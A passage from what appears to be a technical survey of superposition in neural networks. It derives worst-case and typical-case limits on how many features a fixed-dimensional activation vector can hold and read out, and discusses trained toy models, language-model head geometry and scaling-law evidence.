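With a million features to choose from, it is easy to construct a small set of active features that causes a false detection. For almost any feature in a random code, the ten largest positive overlaps with other features sum to about 0.7, so activating those ten features produces a false detection. But a randomly chosen set of ten causes an error with a probability of around $10^{-18}$, so a typical-case calculation would not reveal the problem.

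It isn't clear whether the worst-case or the typical-case guarantee better suits a trained network. Text activates related features together, so the active sets aren't random, but they also aren't chosen to make the readout fail. The typical-case guarantee describes a network well only if the features that occur together don't also have aligned overlaps.

A worst-case argument uses only the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two directions. Interference from $k$ features of value 1 can't exceed $k\mu$, so any set of $k$ features can be read correctly if $k\mu<1/2$. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.11, which guarantees correct readout for up to 4 active features, compared with about 37 under the typical-case bound.

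### Why worst-case linear access needs $k^2$

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a better code or better probes can't improve much on the limit from the overlap argument.

The linear representation hypothesis can be split into two claims. "Linear representation" means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value. "Linear accessibility" means that each feature $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activation vector gives the feature's value to within an error $\epsilon$. The probe doesn't have to equal the feature's own direction, but it must work for every input with up to $k$ active features whose values lie between −1 and 1.

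Random codes show how many dimensions are enough. If all overlaps are below $\epsilon/k$, the total interference stays below $\epsilon$. The proof of Garg and colleagues implies that random sign codes achieve this, except with probability $\delta$, when

$$d = \frac{2k^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(2\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

For $\epsilon=1/2$ and ignoring $\delta$, this bound is $16k^2\ln n$, compared with $8k\ln n$ in the typical case. The guarantee for every set therefore takes about $2k$ times as many dimensions. The number of features can still grow exponentially with $d$ if $k$ is fixed.

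The harder part is to show that any code needs nearly this many dimensions, whatever its directions and probes. For $n$ large enough compared with $k^3$, Garg and colleagues prove that $d$ must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac nk .$$

The proof looks at the table $C_{ij}=b_i\cdot w_j$, which records how strongly the probe for feature $i$ responds to feature $j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $d$. The argument then has four steps:

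1. By a theorem of Alon, a square table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, every group of $n/(4k+1)$ features therefore contains a pair in which one probe responds to the other feature by at least $\epsilon/k$.
2. Draw a graph that connects all such interfering pairs. Turán's theorem says that a graph in which every large group contains a connection must have many connections overall.
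3. There are so many of them that at least one probe responds this strongly to $2k$ other features.
4. Among these $2k$ responses, at least $k$ have the same sign. Activate those $k$ features and leave the probe's own feature off. The probe now reads at least $k\cdot\epsilon/k=\epsilon$ in absolute value, when it should read nearly zero.

Steps 2 and 3 produce the factor $k^2$. Applying Alon's theorem directly to the whole table would show only that one interfering pair exists.

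For binary features, Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound holds even if the readout only has to land on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU can't beat this bound, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i\cdot h+t)$ is positive exactly when $b_i\cdot h$ exceeds $-t$. More generally, any increasing activation function preserves the order of its inputs, so it can't separate inputs that a linear score has put in the wrong order. This is consistent with the example of two features on one axis, where the ReLU made the values accurate when one feature was active but failed when both were. A worst-case guarantee for $k=2$ would have to cover both cases.

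The theorem limits how much probes overlap with the directions of other features, but the feature directions themselves can still overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues construct readable codes whose directions are all nearly parallel by adding one long common vector to every code. If that vector is three times as long as the original codes, any two feature directions overlap by about 0.9 after rescaling to unit length. A matched filter would then fail as soon as a single other feature was active, but a probe orthogonal to the common vector still works. A Wiener filter would find such probes because the common vector dominates the covariance. Measured overlaps therefore show how well a matched filter can read a code, but the best linear readout may do much better. If directions and probes all have lengths close to 1, however, different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

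### Threshold readout of a fixed code

The derivation of the random-code bound treats the codes as random, but in a trained network the directions are fixed and the inputs vary. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analyze this situation for binary features, asking when the readout of the Elhage autoencoder, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$, is positive for exactly the active features.

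In their random model, features are active independently and equally often, and $k$ is the average number active. For a tight frame with unit directions, the interference again has a variance of at most $k/d$. All features are read correctly with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$k\le d\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)}-\frac{\mu}{6}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is still the largest overlap. If $\mu$ is small compared with $1/\log n$, this allows $k$ of order $d/\log n$, with the same factor of 8 as the random-code bound. The bias that achieves it is a cut-off at half the signal, plus a correction for the average interference.

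This supports using the bound as a baseline, because a learned code has the same typical-case capacity as a random one if its directions are evenly spread and have no large overlaps. The condition on $\mu$ is stricter than necessary, however. With a million features, the formula gives no guarantee unless $\mu$ is below about 0.05. Random codes in 4,096 dimensions have a largest overlap of 0.11, but the random-code calculation shows that detection usually works for them.

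Estimating feature values accurately allows far fewer active features than detecting which features are present. To keep every estimate within $\delta$ of the true value, Ivanitskiy and colleagues replace the 1 in the numerator with $\delta^2$ and multiply the overlap term by $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.1$, this allows only about a hundredth as many active features as detection does.

The worst case has an exact test. An absent feature's reading is highest when the $k$ features with the largest positive overlaps with it are active. An active feature's reading is lowest when the other $k-1$ active features are those with the most negative overlaps with it. A cut-off can separate absent from active if the highest absent reading is below the lowest active reading, so one can find the largest safe $k$ by sorting each row of the overlap matrix.

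The calculation is easy for an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame in which all overlaps have the same size, the smallest $\mu$ possible for the given $n$ and $d$. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is ±1/7. An absent feature has a readout of 4/7 if four active features each overlap it by +1/7. An active feature has a readout of $1-3/7$, also 4/7, if three other active features each overlap it by −1/7. No cut-off can separate these two cases, so the largest safe $k$ is three. This limit is for the worst case, and some larger sets can still be recovered. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a set of six active features that a cut-off at 6/7 recovers perfectly from the same code.

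The worst-case limit on active features for equiangular tight frames is about $\sqrt d/2$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. For Gaussian random codes, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee a limit of only order $\sqrt{d/\log n}$ and prove that it can't exceed order $\sqrt d$. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, their constants guarantee only two active features. If we estimate the largest overlaps in each row from the Gaussian tail and apply their exact test, the true limit appears to be about six, close to the four given by the simple overlap argument.

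These limits apply to matched filters. Borobia and colleagues give an exact test for arbitrary linear probes with a cut-off. The test requires solving one linear programme (an optimization with linear constraints) per feature. They also prove that if a code has more than $d+1$ features and $k$ exceeds about $d/2$, such probes cannot read every feature in every set.

### Sparse recovery

A readout that fits all features together can avoid some errors that a threshold readout makes by testing each feature separately. Suppose *cup* is absent but reads 0.6 because its vector overlaps with those of several active features. A threshold below 0.6 would wrongly count *cup* as present. A joint readout would leave it out, because the other features' vectors already add up to the stored vector and adding *cup* would make the match worse.

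The standard way to do this is basis pursuit, from the field of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Among all lists of feature values $x'$ that reproduce the stored vector exactly, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_{x'}\sum_i |x'_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad Wx'=h .$$

Minimizing the sum of absolute values favours lists with few nonzero entries and is computationally efficient. Garg and colleagues quote the classical result that, for suitable codes, $d$ of order $k\log(n/k)$ is enough to exactly recover every list with at most $k$ nonzero values.

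A rough count shows why the dimension grows only linearly with $k$. There are about $(en/k)^k$ sets of $k$ features, and for any one of them, the chance that a random code makes its directions hard to separate falls exponentially with $d$. To rule this out for all sets, $d$ has to grow with the logarithm of their number, which is about $k\ln(n/k)$. This dimension is enough because sparse recovery can, in effect, use a different linear readout for each set to cancel the interference among its features, whereas the probes of Garg and colleagues must be the same for every set.

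The code has to be suitable, as random codes are with high probability. Well-separated directions alone are not enough, because the three directions at 120° in a plane are well separated but still cancel. The usual sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, which says that $W$ approximately preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list of values. A code can have this property without being random, but one would need to check it for a trained network.

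The random-code bound of $8k\ln(n/\delta)$ grows linearly in $k$, as in sparse recovery, but with a far simpler readout. This is possible because the readout is allowed to fail on rare sets. The factor of $k^2$ appears only when a fixed linear readout must work for every set.

### The same vector with different readouts

For a vector with 4,096 dimensions and a list of one million features, the results give these limits on $k$:

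| Readout | Code | Active sets covered | Growth of $d$ | Largest $k$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Random | Most | $k\log n$ | 37 |
| Threshold, by largest overlap | Random | All | $k^2\log n$ | 4 |
| Threshold | Equiangular tight frame | All | $k^2$ | 32 |
| Sparse recovery | Random | All | $k\log(n/k)$ | about 50 to 250 |

(The 37 comes from $d=8k\ln n$, which limits the average number of errors to one per input; the exact Gaussian tail gives 0.07. The range for sparse recovery assumes a constant between 8 and 2 in front of $k\ln(n/k)$, because the theorem doesn't specify one.)

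The limit of 32 is hypothetical, because equiangular tight frames exist only for certain pairs of $n$ and $d$, and this isn't one of them. They also can't have more than $d(d+1)/2$ directions, so the number of directions can't grow exponentially with $d$ as it does in random codes. Still, arranging the directions to eliminate the few large overlaps of a random code would raise the worst-case limit from about six to 32, close to the random code's limit in the typical case.

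### What one layer can compute

A standard network layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function to each component, so it can carry out a threshold readout in one step. Elhage and colleagues gave one reason to expect linear representations, which is that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature "in a single step".

The layer's matrix can contain any probes, including those of a Wiener filter, and using them takes no more computation than using the feature directions themselves, as a matched filter does. Training can find suitable weights without the computationally demanding matrix inversion that VSA models avoid. The fairest random-code baseline for a layer is therefore the best linear readout of a random code followed by a cut-off. This baseline differs noticeably from the usual matched-filter bound only when there are few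 features per dimension.

Basis pursuit doesn't fit into one layer, since solving the optimization normally takes many steps. Several layers might approximate it, but Garg and colleagues leave open the analysis of even two-layer decoders. Picking the largest of many readouts, as VSAs do for a known slot, also requires comparisons that a ReLU doesn't make.

Researchers who look for features with a sparse autoencoder face a similar limit because, as Shi and colleagues note, the encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder is also a threshold readout. If a network held features that only sparse recovery could separate, neither the next layer nor the encoder would detect them reliably.

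The next layer also has a limited number of neurons, and each neuron is one probe. A layer with 16,000 neurons can therefore read at most 16,000 features separately, even if a million are readable. The capacity bounds count the features available for a layer to read, and don't measure how many it reads at once.

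## Whether learned directions overlap less than random ones

In a random code, the squared overlap between two features averages $1/d$. Training can move directions further apart, so a trained network might have less interference and room for more features, but geometry limits the gain. The limit is easiest to state when all features are equally strong and equally frequent, because then there is no reason to give one more room than another.

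### The smallest possible average

Collect all the overlaps in the $n\times n$ matrix $G=W^\top W$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w_i\cdot w_j$. The directions have unit length, so the diagonal entries are 1 and the eigenvalues of $G$ add up to $n$. At most $d$ of these eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in a $d$-dimensional space. The squared entries of $G$ have the same total as its squared eigenvalues, and this total is smallest when $d$ eigenvalues all equal $n/d$. It is then $d(n/d)^2=n^2/d$. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves the frame bound:

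$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{n^2}{d}-n=\frac{n(n-d)}{d}.$$

Shi and colleagues give a short version of this proof and note that tight frames reach the bound and no other codes do. In a random code, each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $1/d$ on average, for a total of $n(n-1)/d$. The most that training can save is the difference, $n(d-1)/d$. As a fraction of the random total, this is

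$$\frac{d-1}{n-1}\approx\frac dn .$$

Compared with random directions, the best possible arrangement lowers the mean squared overlap by about half at two features per dimension, 10% at ten and 1% at a hundred. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the reduction is 0.4%.

The possible improvement over random directions in average squared overlap shrinks as the number of directions grows, because many random directions already cover the space almost evenly. For $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the nonzero eigenvalues of their Gram matrix scatter around $n/d$ with a relative standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is only 10% at a hundred features per dimension. A better arrangement can lower the average only by evening out this scatter.

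Capacity depends exponentially on noise, so the lower noise of a tight frame still matters when there are few features per dimension. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features and ten tolerated false detections, a matched filter could read about 14,600 features from a random code and, by the same Gaussian calculation, about 32,000 from a tight frame. With 50 active features and five tolerated false detections, a random code allows 1.7 million features, and a tight frame adds less than 3%.

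A Wiener filter on a random code also reached 32,000, because filtering and spreading the directions evenly both lower the mean squared interference to the same limit. The filter does this by changing the probes instead of the directions. Combining the two methods gives no further reduction, since on a tight frame the Wiener filter is only a rescaled matched filter. Spreading the directions evenly therefore barely reduces the average interference compared with a random code that has the best linear readout, which is the fair baseline for a network layer.

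### The largest single overlap

A better arrangement can do much more about the worst pair. Among $n$ random directions there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each overlap is roughly Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The expected number of pairs that overlap by more than $t$ in either direction is at most about $n^2e^{-dt^2/2}$, which falls to one at

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{4\ln n}{d}}.$$

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions this is 0.116, slightly above the 0.11 that the exact Gaussian tail gives.

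The lower limit follows from the frame bound. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one, so

$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\quad\text{for }n\gg d.$$

The Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap, is 0.0156 in the example, about a seventh of the largest overlap in a random code. The gap between the two widens slowly as the number of features grows, while the gap in average overlap closes.

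Only equiangular tight frames reach the Welch bound exactly, and they are rare. One always exists for $n=d+1$ (the corners of a regular simplex), and the six diagonals of an icosahedron form one in three dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a classical result that, except when $n=d+1$ or $n=2d$, the reciprocal of the common overlap must be an odd integer. In 4,096 dimensions the reciprocal is greater than 64, so it would have to be at least 65. This allows at most 134,120 directions, or about 33 per dimension, far below the general limit of $d(d+1)/2$, which is 8.4 million here.

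But the overlaps in a network don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose we combine the 4,096 coordinate axes with the 4,096 rows of a Hadamard matrix, which are mutually orthogonal and have components of ±1/64 after scaling. Any two of these 8,192 directions have an overlap of 0 or ±1/64. Kerdock codes extend the construction to 2,049 bases in this dimension, which gives 8.4 million directions, no two of which overlap by more than 1/64.

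Such codes are much better than random ones in the worst case, where removing the few large overlaps could raise the number of active features a threshold readout can handle from about six to 32. They make little difference for a typical set of active features, because typical noise depends on the mean squared overlap, and a single overlap of 0.11 moves a readout only about a fifth of the way to a cut-off at 1/2.

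### Polygons in small trained models

Elhage and colleagues studied how their autoencoder arranges features that all have the same importance and activation probability. They used 400 features and 30 dimensions, and varied the activation probability. Represented features have columns of length close to 1, so the sum of the squared column lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing the number of dimensions $d$ by this sum gives the dimensions per represented feature.

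The number of dimensions per feature falls as features activate less often, with plateaus near 1 and then near 1/2. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

To see what happens to individual features, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature $i$ as

$$D_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_j\cdot\hat w_i)^2},$$

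where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to unit length. For unit directions, this is 1 divided by one plus the feature's total squared overlap with the others. Each member of an antipodal pair has $D_i=1/(1+1)=1/2$. In a triangle, a feature has two overlaps of −1/2, so $D_i=1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=2/3$. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature, many of the points fell on a few such fractions:

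| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Overlaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −1/3 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −1/2 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | both signs |

(A square antiprism is a cube-like solid with the top face turned by 45° against the bottom one.)

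The 30-dimensional space holds many of these shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape.

The dimensionalities of all features can't add up to more than $d$. By the formula, each feature in a random code has a dimensionality of about $1/(1+n/d)$, so the total is two thirds of $d$ at two features per dimension and 99% of $d$ at a hundred. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, proved that when the total reaches $d$ in the toy model, each feature lies within a single eigenspace of $WW^\top$, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. This accounts for all the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found.

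Feature dimensionalities can add up to the full total without the overlaps being as small as possible. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate their theory with a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to each other in three dimensions. The dimensionalities add up to $3\cdot\tfrac23+2\cdot\tfrac12=3$. The total squared overlap is 3.5, while the frame bound for five features in three dimensions is 3.33 and the random average is 6.67. In training, Elhage and colleagues found points at dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, rather than the 3/5 that each feature would have in a tight frame of five features in three dimensions.

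This happens because the toy model doesn't penalize all overlaps equally. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference, so only positive overlaps increase the loss. Every overlap in the triangle and the pair is negative or zero. A tight frame of five unit directions in three dimensions has less total squared overlap, but at least one of its overlaps is always positive and therefore increases the loss.

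### Why the polygons matter only at small ratios

Overlaps can avoid being positive only up to two features per dimension. For any set of unit directions,

$$\sum_{i\neq j}w_i\cdot w_j=\Big\|\sum_i w_i\Big\|^2-n\;\ge\;-n,$$

so a feature's overlaps with all the others add up to at least −1 on average. By the frame bound, their squares add up to at least $n/d-1$ on average. No overlap is larger than 1 in size, so squaring can only shrink it, and the sizes must also add up to at least $n/d-1$. If no overlap is positive, the sizes add up to at most 1, and therefore $n/d\le 2$.

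A set of $d$ antipodal pairs reaches this limit exactly. It minimizes the total squared overlap for $n=2d$, and a ReLU can remove all the interference from a single active feature. This is probably why antipodal pairs appear in the trained models over such a wide range of activation probabilities.

Beyond that point the advantage shrinks quickly. At ten features per dimension, the absolute values of a feature's overlaps sum to at least 9, and the negative overlaps can exceed the positive ones by at most 1. Positive overlaps therefore make up at least 44% of the total, compared with half in a random code.

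| Features per dimension, $n/d$ | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest saving in squared overlap | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Dimensionality per feature, random code | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| Dimensionality per feature, tight frame | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| Smallest possible share of positive overlap | 0% | 44% | 49% |

A network with two features per dimension can therefore be much better organized than a random code, but at a hundred features per dimension, neither the average size of its overlaps nor the balance of their signs can be much more favourable.

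The sign of an overlap matters less when more features are active, because negative interference then also lowers the readouts of features that are present, and a ReLU can't restore them.

The particular shapes may not generalize either. Elhage and colleagues call the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect it is partly a peculiarity of their model. Shi and colleagues point out that a related toy model with a quadratic objective favours one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms small polytopes.

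### Larger versions of the toy model

If the geometric argument is right, the polygons should be replaced by something that looks more like noise as $n$ grows. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) analyzes the large-$n$ limit of a version of the toy model in which the readout directions can differ from the feature directions. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues' summary, every feature's readout responds to its own feature with the same strength, and its responses to the other features are small with zero mean. The bias is nearly the same small negative number for every feature.

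One would expect this interference from a random code, but it doesn't prove that the learned code is random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the overlaps of an equiangular tight frame look similar if its directions add up to approximately zero. The overlaps then average almost exactly zero and have both signs, but they are all the same size. One has to check how much the sizes vary to distinguish the two cases.

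### Width, frequency and loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, compared the overlap between learned directions with the overlap between random ones while trying to explain why a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. They suspected that interference between features was responsible.

They trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on features that occur with unequal frequency. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and when active, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The probabilities sum to 1 in most runs, so one feature is active on average. The largest runs had 10,240 features in 8 to 1,024 dimensions, with frequencies that fell with rank exponentially, linearly or as a power law. A second set of runs had 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions, with frequencies proportional to $1/i^\alpha$ and $\alpha$ between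 0 and 2.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. With ordinary weight decay, the model represents roughly the $d$ most frequent features and drops the rest, which they call weak superposition. A negative version pushes every column of $W$ towards length 1, and the model then represents all features with overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition. Strong superposition in these experiments is therefore partly due to the optimizer, rather than to the reconstruction loss alone.

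Under weak superposition, the loss comes almost entirely from the dropped features. The average squared value of an active feature is 4/3, so the loss is about

$$L\approx\frac43\sum_{i\ \text{dropped}}p_i .$$

How quickly the feature frequencies decline then determines how the loss depends on width. If they follow a power law with $\alpha>1$ and the model keeps the top $d$ features, the loss falls as $1/d^{\alpha-1}$. If they decline exponentially or linearly, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

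Under strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. If only feature $j$ is active, the readout of feature $i$ includes a term proportional to $w_i\cdot w_j$. The squared error is then proportional to the squared overlap, which scales as $1/d$. In the large runs, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to $1/d^{a}$ and found $a=1.01\pm0.05$ for exponential frequencies, $1.0\pm0.1$ for power-law frequencies and $0.89\pm0.05$ for linear frequencies. Raising the average number of active features increased the loss roughly in proportion and left the exponent unchanged.

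The exponent rises above 1 when a few features dominate. For power-law frequencies, the measured exponent is roughly the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, so it starts to rise at about $\alpha=1.5$. Liu and colleagues present this rule as an observation. They give a rough argument for the two extremes but do not derive the transition between them.

Frequency also affects the directions. The column lengths fall into two groups, slightly above 1 for frequent features and slightly below 1 for rare ones. The frequent group contains up to about $d^2/2$ features, close to the largest possible number in an equiangular tight frame, and its mean squared overlap is close to the square of the Welch bound. The rare features overlap more. Their mean squared overlaps are all above $1/d$, and some are near 1 and hardly decrease as the model gets wider.

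### Evenly spread or random?

The match with the Welch bound is weak evidence that learned directions overlap less than random ones, because in these runs the bound is nearly the same as the overlap expected from a random code. With 10 dimensions and 50 frequent features, a tight frame has 18% less squared overlap than a random code. With 45 dimensions and all 1,000 features in the frequent group, it has about 4% less. A fitted exponent near 1 is even weaker evidence, since the mean squared overlap is exactly $1/d$ for a random code and almost the same for a tight frame with many features.

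The variance of the absolute overlaps is a better test. It is zero in an equiangular tight frame, where the absolute overlaps are all equal, and about $0.36/d$ in a random code. Liu and colleagues compared their trained models with $d^2/2$ random directions, and most of the models had a much smaller variance, especially when the features had similar frequencies. When the frequencies fell off steeply, the variance could exceed the random value. They think this happens because the most frequent features get extra room, not because the directions become more random.

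So these small models learn directions whose overlaps are measurably more even in size than those of random directions. The improvement is mostly in the largest overlaps, which are smaller, because the average has so little room to fall. These models were also trained in a setting where evenness helps. With one active feature, the interference on an absent feature is a single overlap times the active feature's value. If all overlaps have the same size, one small negative bias can cancel all of the interference. In a random code, the same bias would let the largest overlaps through. With a hundred active features, the interference is a sum of a hundred overlaps and is roughly Gaussian whether or not they are equal in size, so equalizing them would help much less.

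Rare features may have large overlaps because errors on them contribute little to the loss, so the model can save room by crowding them together. Liu and colleagues suggest that the overlaps arise partly because no more than about $d^2/2$ directions fit into the nearly orthogonal arrangement. That explanation is less likely because the limit applies to equiangular frames. A set of $n$ random directions can have a mean squared overlap of $1/d$ even when $n$ is far larger than $d^2/2$, and its largest overlap grows only as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, so no feature needs to have overlaps near 1.

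### Token vectors in language models

Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (all four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last matrix, the language model head, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a row with the final activation vector is that token's score as the next token. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction.

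No row had a length near zero, so the models represent all their tokens. The vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens and most of the models have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap. Liu and colleagues scaled the rows to unit length, computed the overlap of every pair, and found that the mean squared overlap roughly follows $1/d$ across the models. They didn't fit a line to the measurements, which were noisy.

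A trend proportional to $1/d$ doesn't show whether the token vectors overlap less than random ones. For 50,000 tokens, the best possible arrangement would reduce the average squared overlap by only 1.5% in 768 dimensions and 8% in 4,096, which is very hard to detect in noisy data from models with different training and vocabularies. The trend also doesn't determine the constant of proportionality, which is 1 for random vectors. Vectors with twice as much squared overlap at every width would show the same trend.

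Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite this work as evidence that weight matrices in models like GPT-2 have features similar to those of equiangular tight frames. The $1/d$ trend doesn't support that interpretation over a random code. The mean and variance of the absolute overlaps, which Liu and colleagues computed for every model, would allow a sharper test. The variance is zero for an equiangular tight frame, but 0.57 times the squared mean for random directions at any width.

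Overlaps could also be larger than random, and the frame bound doesn't rule this out because it only limits them from below. Suppose that each of 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions had an overlap of 0.5 with 49 related tokens and random overlaps with all the others. The mean squared overlap would only double, but confusing a token with its related tokens would be far easier than in a random code. Liu and colleagues expect some alignment because "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training pulls their vectors together.

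The losses of the language models are a second, less direct piece of evidence. Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four text datasets and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{d^{a}}+L_0,$$

with the same $C$ and $a$ for all models and a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and dataset. They obtained $a=0.91\pm0.04$. For Chinchilla, a family of models that researchers use to study scaling, they inferred $0.88\pm0.06$ from published results. Both are close to the predicted value of 1.

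A loss that falls as $1/d$ would be equally consistent with random and optimal directions, and it might not come from overlaps at all. Wider models usually have more layers, so part of the improvement must come from better processing. Liu and colleagues assume that this part shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier model that predicts the same law because many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, but they think this model mainly applies to networks with more parameters than needed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the language model head but don't identify what causes the loss to scale throughout the network.

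Even a precise measurement of the token vectors would be weak evidence about the features inside a network. The rows of the head are probes that read a prediction, and probes can overlap little even when the feature directions they read overlap a lot. The head's task is also easier than a hidden layer's, because only one token comes next, whereas a hidden layer may have to represent dozens of features at once. Finally, the model's designers chose the number of tokens and the number of dimensions before training, so the network didn't learn the ratio between them.

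## Unequal, rare and correlated features

The frame bound sets a minimum for the average squared overlap over all pairs of features. That average is a good measure of interference only if every pair matters equally. In real data, some features are active on half of all inputs and others on one in a million, errors on some features matter more than errors on others, and related features tend to occur together. A code can therefore have the same average overlap as a random code but far less interference, by placing its large overlaps between pairs of features where they do little harm.

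### Weighting overlaps by use and cost

Suppose first that features are binary and independent, and that feature $j$ is active with probability $p_j$. The noise power of feature $i$ is the average squared interference in its matched-filter readout. With random directions, the products of different overlaps cancel on average, which leaves

$$N_i\approx\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\,p_j .$$

If errors on feature $i$ have a cost $I_i$, like the importance in the toy model's loss, the total cost of interference is

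$$\sum_i I_iN_i=\sum_{i<j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\,(I_i\,p_j+I_j\,p_i).$$

The weight of an overlap therefore depends on how often each of the two features disturbs the other and how much harm that disturbance does. If the harm is equal for all features, an overlap between two features with $p=0.5$ has a weight of 1, and the same overlap between two features with $p=0.001$ has a weight of 0.002. A code that minimizes the weighted sum will therefore have smaller overlaps between common features and larger ones between rare features.

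### When a feature earns its own dimension

In a random code every squared overlap averages $1/d$, so all features have about the same noise power, $K/d$, where $K=\sum_j p_j$ is the average of $k$, the number of active features.

Now give one feature, with activation probability $p$, a direction orthogonal to all the others. It no longer disturbs them, but they have to share one dimension fewer. Their noise power becomes $(K-p)/(d-1)$, which is an improvement if

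$$\frac{K-p}{d-1}<\frac Kd\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac Kd .$$

A feature should get its own dimension if it is active more often than the average number of active features per dimension.

In an example with $d=100$, there are 20 common features at $p=0.5$ and 10,000 rare ones at $p=0.001$. Each group contributes 10 active features on average, so $K=20$ and the threshold is 0.2, which the common features far exceed. Under a random code, the noise power is 0.2 for every feature. If each common feature gets its own dimension, its noise power drops to 0. The rare features then share the other 80 dimensions, and their noise power also falls, to $10/80=0.125$, even though they have a fifth fewer dimensions.

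The threshold falls as the noise falls. A feature with $p=0.15$ would not have met the threshold for its own dimension at the start, but it would once the 20 common features have theirs.

This code is still far too crowded to read. With a noise power of 0.125, a cut-off at 1/2 produces nearly 800 false detections per input among the rare features, compared with 1,300 under the random code. The benefit is clearer with the same features in 1,000 dimensions, where a random code produces about three false detections per input and 20 dedicated dimensions reduce this to about 0.07.

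The rule assumes a readout without a bias, so the steady part of the interference counts as noise. A feature with $p=0.5$ shifts each readout by half its overlap on average, and a bias can subtract that shift. Only the variance $p(1-p)$ then counts, so the random code's noise power in the first example is 0.15 instead of 0.2, and the gain from dedicated dimensions is smaller. In 1,000 dimensions, adding the bias reduces the number of false detections from three to about 0.6. With a bias, a feature that is almost always active also adds little noise, because it is nearly constant.

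For features that aren't binary, the average squared value replaces $p$, so a strong feature can warrant a dedicated dimension at a lower frequency. The rule also leaves out the benefit to the dedicated feature itself, whose readout becomes noise-free. When this is included, dedicating a dimension reduces the total importance-weighted error if the feature's share of all activity plus its share of all importance exceeds about $1/d$. A rare feature can therefore warrant a dimension if it is important enough. In the 100-dimensional example, it would need 1% of the total importance, or about a hundred times the average.

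### How unequal frequencies change the count

The earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features allowed about 14,600 equally frequent features. Each was active on 0.7% of inputs, and its false detections were a tenth as common as its true occurrences. When frequencies are unequal, a limit on the total number of false detections can be met even if most detections of the rarest features are wrong. Applying the same one-to-ten ratio of false detections to true occurrences to every feature is safer.

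Suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, with $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$ (capped at 1) and 100 features active on average. The same Gaussian calculation, with the cut-off at 1/2, gives the following totals:

| | Equal frequencies, random code | Power law, random code | Power law, dedicated dimensions for common features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated dimensions | 0 | 0 | about 720 |
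| Noise power of the shared features | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Features, $n$ | 14,600 | 2,450 | about 80,000 |
| Features per dimension, $n/d$ | 3.6 | 0.6 | 20 |

(These figures ignore the variation in the number of active features from input to input.)

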